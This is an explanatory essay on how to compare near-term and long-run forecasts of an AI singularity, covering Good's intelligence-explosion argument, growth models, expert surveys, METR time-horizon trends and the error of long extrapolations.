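# How to judge forecasts of an AI singularity: decades away or within a few years

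## What the two kinds of forecast claim, and the terms they use

A technological singularity is, loosely, a point past which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Forecasters have put dates on something like it since the 1960s, and their current dates differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books popularized the word "singularity", predicts a singularity in 2045. Near-term forecasts, such as the one for 2027, put their event within about ten years, and usually within five. Long-run forecasts put theirs 20 to 50 years away, as Kurzweil's did when he first published it in 2005, 40 years ahead of his date.

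Most of the 18-year gap between 2027 and 2045 comes from the two forecasts dating different events, not from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher roughly as an AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. A company could reach that point without anything looking different outside it that day. Kurzweil's 2045 date is for a change in human beings. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, quotes him as expecting brain–computer interfaces, around that year, that extend the human cortex with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He still expects computers to reach human intelligence much earlier, in 2029, according to *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report published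 by Mediafax in October 2026. The two forecasts for AI itself are therefore about two years apart, though their milestones don't match exactly, and the other 16 years are for what Kurzweil thinks has to happen afterwards.

Because the events differ, evidence can move one date without moving the other. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of shorter forecasts, and adds that Anthropic redacted the most important data. The report bears on when research will be automated, but not on whether tiny robots can safely enter the brain through its capillaries,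 which is part of Kurzweil's route to 2045. Similarly, a decade of poor progress on brain implants would push back the 2045 date without affecting the 2027 one.

### Good's argument and Vinge's word

Both kinds of forecast draw on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers later filled in a step that Good left implicit. With that step included it runs:

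1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first one, then it can design something better than the best that people can design, and therefore something better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the successor of that one.

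Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Someone can accept Good's argument without expecting a singularity soon, because its five steps don't specify how long each generation of machines takes or how much better each one is. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, as Good said, but the total gain never passes 20 points. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defends a version of the argument that allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after it, and that excludes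 cases in which a disaster or a deliberate decision stops the work. He also notes that the argument assumes intelligence is a single quantity by which different systems can be ranked. He guessed at the time that the odds of human-level AI before 2100 were somewhat over one half, though its arrival within three decades would surprise him.

Good also wrote as if the loop starts only once a machine is better than everyone at everything. Most later writers drop that condition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" in a broad sense that covers any case in which AI contributes to building better AI, even if people still do almost all of the work.

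The word "singularity" has a separate history. The physicist and mathematician John von Neumann had used it in conversation, by the recollection of his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, for a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached it to superhuman intelligence. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His reasoning was an analogy. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection; people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster; machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would open a gap of the same order again. Vinge thought that computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology might each produce the superhuman mind. Without one,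 he expected only a glut of technical riches. He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (He also said what failure would look like: hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.)

Vinge's definition concerns what people can foresee. "Singularity" has a narrower meaning in mathematics, where the relevant sense here is a finite date at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers finds both senses in the literature on AI, along with a middle one that he treats as the core, which is Good's explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. To avoid confusion, it helps to call this middle sense an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, and to specify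 each time whether "singularity" is meant loosely or mathematically.

Either the loose or the mathematical singularity can occur without the other. Ord gives an example of a harmless infinity. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them grows, and it becomes infinite on the day the AI stops making mistakes altogether, even though its success rate has only crept up to 100%. Kurzweil doubted that the mathematical kind would ever occur, and Ord quotes him as finding it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

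### Three ways to grow

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in super-exponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a power law and reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows how many years a quantity takes to grow from 1 to various levels under one example of each.

| Level reached | Exponential: each doubling takes 2 years | Super-exponential without an infinity: 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months ... | Hyperbolic: 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months ... |
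|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 5.9 | 3.996 |
| 1,048,576 | 40 | 7.2 | 3.999996 |
| Infinity | never | never | 4 |

The two right-hand columns look alike for the first three or four doublings, so a curve fitted to a few years of data may not distinguish them. They diverge later because their doubling times add up differently. In the hyperbolic column, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on stays below 4 however many terms are added, so the quantity grows without limit as time approaches 4. In the middle column, 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ and so on eventually passes any number, so the quantity can become enormous but is always finite.

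The hyperbolic column is a simplified form of an argument by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. If AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, then each time computing speed doubles, the artificial researchers work twice as fast and the next doubling takes half as long. Ord's version uses the 2-year figure given here. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, then every two once the artificial research community is as large as the human one. In his version the date also depends on money. If a year's spending buys, at constant prices, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists together, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With the same equations, it takes 11 years on a tenth of the budget and more than 21 on a hundredth.

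How quickly the doubling times shrink matters as much as the budget. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, instead of 50% less, the model reaches infinity after 20 years instead of 4. Changing one number in the same model can therefore turn a near-term date into a long-run one.

Nobody working on these models seems to expect a real infinity. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this sort usually mean the equations are breaking down as they approach that point, and he settled for a forecast of at least hundredfold growth in the 11 years. In the table's hyperbolic column, the twentieth doubling takes two minutes, and somebody or something would have to design, make and install a new generation of chips in that time. Modellers read the date of the infinity as one by which their model has stopped describing the world. Ord points out that a hyperbola may still fit much of the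 growth well, just as an exponential describes the early part of many processes that later flatten out. We then need to find out how far up the curve the fit holds, which can't be determined from the date of the infinity.

The level of intelligence a forecast predicts needs as much care as its date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California site, quotes Kurzweil as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In a 2024 talk reported by the trade site NAB Amplify, he said a millionfold by the same year. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings, or 20 years in the exponential column.

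### What a single year leaves out

A forecast year usually comes from a probability distribution, which gives a probability to each future year and to "never". The median is the year by which those probabilities add up to 50%. A forecaster with a median of 2030 thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2030 as to happen later or never. Forecasters also revise their medians. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder, a milestone short of the superhuman AI researcher, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

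Two forecasters can disagree about whether something is "likely" while giving it similar probabilities. The AI Futures forecasters say the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the probability under 50%, "but not so far under". The two estimates might differ by 10 or 15 percentage points.

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If one forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate of 10%, the chance that the event happens in the first year is 10%, in the second 9% (10% of the remaining 90%), and in the third 8.1%. The cumulative chance passes 50% in the seventh year. If another forecaster assumes a constant rate of 3%, it passes 50% in the 23rd year. Newspapers would report these forecasts as "seven years away" and "decades away", but the second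 still implies a 14% chance that the event happens within five years, and the first a 12% chance that it doesn't happen within 20.

With a constant hazard rate, the median forecast stays the same number of years away. If five years pass and nothing happens, the median date becomes five years later, and the forecaster can still say "23 years away". The economist John Quiggin jokes about this kind of forecast in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), where superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke applies only to forecasters who think nothing is building up. Anyone who believes that progress accumulates needs to use a hazard rate that rises over time and explain what is raising it.

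### The assumptions behind any date

Near-term and long-run forecasts both include a trend, a feedback loop, and an explanation of how AI capabilities would affect the world.

Kurzweil bases his forecast on a trend in computing. Quiggin identifies Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as the key to the whole case. Kokotajlo and his colleagues rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One reason for their April revision was that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over ten doublings, that change brings a forecast date forward by 15 months.

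The feedback loop determines whether the trend keeps its pace. Ten doublings at two years each take 20 years. If the first takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all ten take about 13 years. If each takes half as long as the one before, they take just under 4 years. A forecast that leaves out the loop implicitly assumes that its strength is zero.

The two opening forecasts differ most in what has to happen for them to come true. A superhuman AI researcher only has to work in one laboratory, on that laboratory's own problems. Kurzweil's singularity depends on medicine, manufacturing and the consent of a great many people. Even a superhuman AI researcher may be further away than it seems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of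 real research tasks an AI can finish. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published any of comparable detail. His evidence and METR's therefore come largely from different companies and don't flatly contradict each other.

A forecast date is easiest to test by checking its parts in the order they depend on one another. The event, its probability and any attached conditions come first, because the later numbers mean nothing without them. Next come the trends, which raise the questions of how far a recent run of capability results can be extended, whether long-run trends in population, output and computing support a date, and how long the supply of computing can keep growing. The third step is to examine the feedback loop in which AI does AI research, asking whether that research would keep accelerating in theory and whether measurements show that AI is already speeding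 research up. The route from capability to the economy follows. Forecasters' track records come late, since a good record can't justify a date if the trend behind it has ended, and probabilities for particular years come last.

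## Establish the event, the probability and the condition behind each date

To compare two forecasts, we need four things about each: the event, the probability that the forecaster gives it by the stated date, any condition attached, and when the forecaster said it. Headlines usually supply one or two of these. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reported an interview with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Written out, his forecast is:

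- Event: "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The article gives no definition from Hassabis.
- Probability: none. "Could arrive" is compatible with 10% and with 90%.
- Condition: none.
- Date of the forecast: October 2026.

The last item matters because Hassabis keeps changing his estimate. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, in May 2026 he said around 2030 or possibly sooner, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029. The latest date in his range moved from about 2035 to 2029 in ten months, so anyone who quotes him needs to give the month.

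The AI Futures forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is much more complete. Lifland and colleagues published it on 10 November 2026 with a defined event, a rough probability ("likely", so more than 50%) and the condition about a deliberate slowdown. A newspaper that leaves out the condition reports a stronger claim than they made, because the forecast then includes a guess about what companies and governments will do.

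Small changes of wording can also change the probability a great deal. Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* quotes two statements that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made about a month apart in 2025. In January he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. In February he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. A headline could shorten either one to "Amodei: 2027", but only the January statement makes arrival by then more likely than not.

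Nobody can grade a forecast without a defined event. Checking Hassabis's date in 2030 would be hard when researchers disagree even about whether AGI existed in 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists while 3.9% said that nobody can build it. About a fifth of them would therefore grade "AGI by 2028" as already correct, and a few would never grade it as correct. They disagreed even though Cybernews had given them a definition, roughly a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

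A vague forecast can sometimes be repaired. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that prediction precisely enough for events to prove it true or false, then describes what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for it to be on course. (The post's author thought it unlikely to come true.)

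### The events in order

Most of the events that forecasters date fit into a rough order, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. **Automated coder.** By the AI Futures Project's definition, the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than go back to writing code without AI.
2. **Superhuman AI researcher.** The AI now also has to replace the people who decide which experiments are worth running, a skill that forecasters call research taste.
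3. **AI that does all white-collar work.** Definitions vary here. The AI Futures version has to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, uses the full automation of remote work.
4. **High-level machine intelligence.** *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, leaving aside tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. This includes physical work.
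5. **Automation of every occupation.** For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.
6. **Explosive growth.** World output grows by about 30% a year or more, and so doubles in under three years.

We can use this order to quickly check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. If a stronger event includes a weaker one, the stronger one can't be more probable by any given date, and its median can't come earlier. AI research is white-collar work, so a forecaster's probability for the third event by 2028 should be no higher than for the second. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts meet this condition, since they give 35–65% for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 and call the superhuman researcher likely.

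The check is less useful further down the list. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, which makes the fourth and fifth events look nearly the same. The fifth comes later in the list only because researchers give it later dates. Explosive growth describes the economy rather than what machines can do, so it could begin before every occupation can be automated, or still not have begun long afterwards.

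Some definitions don't fit the order. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the AGI definition on Metaculus, a forecasting site, is both too strict and too loose. It requires robotics, which lags behind, but it doesn't require the AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Forecasts current in late 2026

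The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, uses an unusually demanding definition for the third event. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI has to be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The word "every" makes this hard, since an AI that managed it in 99 occupations out of 100 wouldn't count. The cost limit is fairly lenient, because running AGI can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, whereas high-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than people.

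AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, published its latest survey in September 2026. The surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Forecaster | Event | Date and probability | Condition | When forecast |
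|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, "likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that does all white-collar work | Before 2028, 35–65% | Not repeated for this figure | November 2026 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI, undefined | 2028 or 2029, no probability | None given | October 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as defined above | 2050, 50% | A majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | April–May 2026 |
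| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | High-level machine intelligence | 2042, 50% | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 round) | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Automation of every occupation | 2098, 50% | As above | December 2024 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045, 50% | None given | April 2025 |

The dates in the right-hand column span almost two years. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published their answers 21 months later, so a headline that calls 2042 the researchers' view "in September 2026" misdates the forecast. Erdil's figure is from April 2025, when he wrote that his median was about 20 years away and gave a chance of around 30% within ten. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, he said an AI could replace a remote worker outright around 2045. Tamay Besiroglu, also a guest, expected this somewhat sooner but said it depended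 on what replacing a remote worker meant.

The panel's 2050 needs the most care, because the condition hides part of the distribution. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
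- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional chance therefore passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, not in 2050. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. It puts the panel's date later than Erdil's, even though his essay is a standard statement of the case for later dates. He gives a 50% chance of a similar event by about 2045.

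The panelists were also forecasting what panelists will say, which isn't quite the same as forecasting AGI. One of the institute's reports had to be corrected over this difference, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would judge by 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events, but the report presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario itself. The AGI question depends on a majority of panelists, so the two probabilities are probably closer, but a panel that is slow to agree would still delay the date.

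The AI Impacts survey puts high-level machine intelligence at 2042, while the panel puts AGI at 2050. High-level machine intelligence should be harder to reach, and so come later, because it includes physical work and has to cost less than human labour. The two groups may really disagree, but the gap may also come from the wording of the questions, which AI Impacts' own results suggest can move the answer by decades.

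### How wording changes a survey's answer

The first round of the survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 round had 2,778 participants from six publication venues, up from about 700 participants from two venues the year before. Portfolio reports that for the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The team that ran the survey thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

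*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence and others about the automation of every occupation. It also varied the form of the question. In the fixed-years framing, researchers give the probability that something will happen by a certain year (10, 20 and 50 years from the survey in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire). In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the year by which it will reach a certain probability. AI Impacts then combines the answers into one aggregate forecast.

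The table gives the years in which that aggregate reaches 50%. I calculated the 2016 figure for occupations by adding 122 years to the year of the survey.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is largest at the later dates. In the 2023 round, the aggregate forecast reached a 10% chance in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every occupation, a gap of ten years. At a 50% chance, the gap was 69 years.

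Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may contribute. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of actual doctors and teachers losing their jobs, and of the laws and customs that stand in the way, even though both questions are about what machines could do. The gap is at least 56 years in every round, so we can't infer much about who is more optimistic from the eight years between the survey's 2042 and the panel's 2050.

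Changes over time are more informative, because the wording stays much the same. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' date for every task moved 13 years earlier and their date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Both dates moved earlier again in 2024. Part of the 2023 drop may come from asking different people, because AI Impacts went from surveying researchers at two venues to six that year.

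### The most likely year and the median

The most likely single year in an AI forecast, or mode, often comes well before the median, because the forecast can't extend into the past but can spread a lot of probability thinly over many distant years. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, from earlier in 2026, of when an AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

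Ord also divides the same distribution by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The next term is the most likely, but there is a 65% chance that the AI arrives in another term or never.

This difference caused much of the confusion over *AI 2027*, the scenario of an intelligence explosion that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began and 2028 by the time they published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by another member of the team. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The others had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance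 that events would move at least that fast.

Many journalists took the title *AI 2027* for a confident prediction. When the team published new forecasts around the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported a long delay after comparing the old most likely year with a new median or with the output of the team's model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and starting from 2027, his old most likely year, adds a year to the apparent delay. Some newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the model had produced from Lifland's settings. That date was the model's output with every input set to its median, which can differ significantly from the median of many simulated runs.

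Someone who reads only the titles would miss how the team's forecasts changed between April 2025 and November 2026. In April 2025, one author considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion. In the November 2026 update, all the forecasters give the superhuman AI researcher a better than even chance of arriving in 2027, if nobody slows the work down. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland says his own median for the superhuman AI researcher was around 2030 before METR's report on Anthropic.

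### Holding 2027 and 2050 at the same time

One person can accept both the AI Futures date of 2027 and a median of 2050 for the panel's AGI, as in the following example with made-up numbers.

1. She gives a superhuman AI researcher a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work down.
2. She thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027. Her unconditional probability is then 0.5 × 55% = 27.5%.
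3. If the AI researcher does arrive in 2027, she gives the panel's AGI a 90% chance by 2050. This contributes 0.275 × 90%, or about 25%.
4. If it doesn't, she gives AGI a 35% chance by 2050. This contributes 0.725 × 35%, or about 25%.
5. The total is 50%, so her median for AGI is 2050.

She can agree that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, on the stated condition, and that AGI has an even chance of arriving after 2050. Her numbers are consistent, but the 35% is hard to defend. It means that if 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, she thinks the next 23 years probably won't be enough either. She would need a reason for this, such as a slowdown that lasts for decades or an obstacle that appears only close to the goal.

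The actual forecasters don't agree in this way. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of its AGI by 2039. Different definitions don't explain the gap, because the AI Futures definition requires AI to beat top experts and is in most respects harder to meet. The panel's definition does require a commercial product, but a company would have to keep its best system private for a decade for that to account for the difference.

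Some of the gap comes from when the forecasts were made. The panel answered in April and May, about six months before METR's report. To allow for this, we can compare the panel's answers with forecasts from January 2026, when Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035 and Kokotajlo's was December 2030. The panel's unconditional median a few months later was in the late 2050s. The forecasters were therefore more than 20 years apart on roughly the same event before the report was published, and most of that gap looks like real disagreement.

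Removing the panel's condition widens this gap, and comparing similar events hardly narrows it. With Kurzweil's 2045, by contrast, most of the gap disappeared once we compared forecasts for the same event.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that forecasters can expect the same rise in benchmark scores as everyone else and still give later dates, because they think the benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing all human work. It names this as a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of people at Mechanize, an AI start-up.

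## Test how far a capability trend can be extrapolated

Many near-term forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. It has doubled every few months for years. If it keeps doubling at this rate, within about four years an AI will be able to do a programming task that takes a person a year. How much we can trust this projection depends on how far it extends beyond the data and how closely METR's tasks resemble the work in the forecast.

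### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
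3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success on short tasks and falls towards zero on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Its success rate averages about 50% across two-hour tasks but varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if it is hard to split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

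In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the doubling times in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old set (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
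| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by 34 days, mainly because METR changed the tasks. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. He adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

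### From 16 hours to a work-year

When METR added its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its January set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours that month, the horizon would have to double almost seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. That would take 1.7 years if it doubles every 89 days, or 3.7 years if it doubles every 196 days, so an AI would reach 2,000 hours in early 2028 or early 2030.

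We can change the assumptions and see how much the answer moves:

- A target ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, which is 10 months at the fast rate and 21 at the slow one.
- At an 80% success rate, the starting point is about 4 hours instead of 16. This adds two doublings, for a total of 2.2 or 4.8 years.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the original seven take 1.3 or 2.8 years.
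- With the slow rate, the longer target and the 80% success rate together, the AI takes 6.6 years.

All of these dates fall within ten years, so a forecast can be near-term without assuming the most favourable doubling time. It must still assume that the doublings continue and that 2,000 or 20,000 hours is the right target. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the choice of target a huge weakness of their earlier method, because they don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They have since added two other ways to set the milestone, from companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three give similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three methods extrapolate recent fast growth and would fail if it stopped. Lifland seems to take that possibility seriously,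 since in August 2026 his median for the automated coder was January 2030 but his 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

We can also check the trend against later results. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra (2026) had called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If GPT-6 Astra really can do tasks that take a person a working week, it reached her 40-hour threshold before December.

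The 89-day doubling time gave a more accurate forecast than hers. Starting from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, it gives a little under 50 hours for Astra in early September 2026, while the 196-day doubling time gives about 14. This is some evidence for the faster rate, but the test covers only nine months, METR changed its tasks during that time, and the figure for Astra is second-hand.

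Growth could still slow within a few years. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, attributes the fast growth since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training quickly because it began as a small share of their computing. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing, so the post predicts that the horizon will return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. If that happens in May 2027, the seven doublings from 16 hours would take about 2.5 years instead of 1.7. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

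Others expect the growth rate to increase. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common argument that an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A commenter objected that being able to finish a feature in several weeks doesn't mean a junior developer can lead a project for several years. Early data didn't favour the argument either. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, although the two are hard to tell apart over a few doublings.

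### Why the same trend is no use at 20 years

Over 20 years, the horizon doubles 82 times at the fast rate and 37 times at the slow rate, a difference of 45 doublings, or a factor of about 35 trillion. Even at the slow rate, the AI could do a single task that would take a person over a billion years of work. Nobody knows what such a task would be, and the measure stops being meaningful well before 2046.

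The economists J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond derived a general rule for how quickly extrapolation errors grow in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the drift from the past *m* years, projects it *t* years ahead, and goes wrong in two ways:

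1. There will be *t* more shocks that nobody can predict. If each has a variance of 1, together they have a variance of *t*.
2. The estimated drift is also wrong, because it includes the average of *m* past shocks. That average has a variance of 1/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the *t* years, which multiplies the error by *t* and its variance by *t*², giving *t*²/*m*.

The typical error is the square root of the sum, √(*t* + *t*²/*m*), in units of one typical yearly shock. The two parts are equal when *t* = *m*, which means the forecast looks as far ahead as its data go back. When a forecast looks further ahead than that, the main source of error is a wrong estimate of the drift, and the error grows almost in proportion to how far ahead it looks.

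| Years ahead | Error with 7 years of data | Error with 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| 50 | 20.2 | 36.1 |

METR's whole series covers about seven years, and the run since 2024 that gives the 89-day figure covers about two. If the yearly shock is typically one doubling (a number chosen only for illustration), a forecast based on seven years of data is typically wrong by a factor of 3 after two years, 440 after 20, and over a million after 50.

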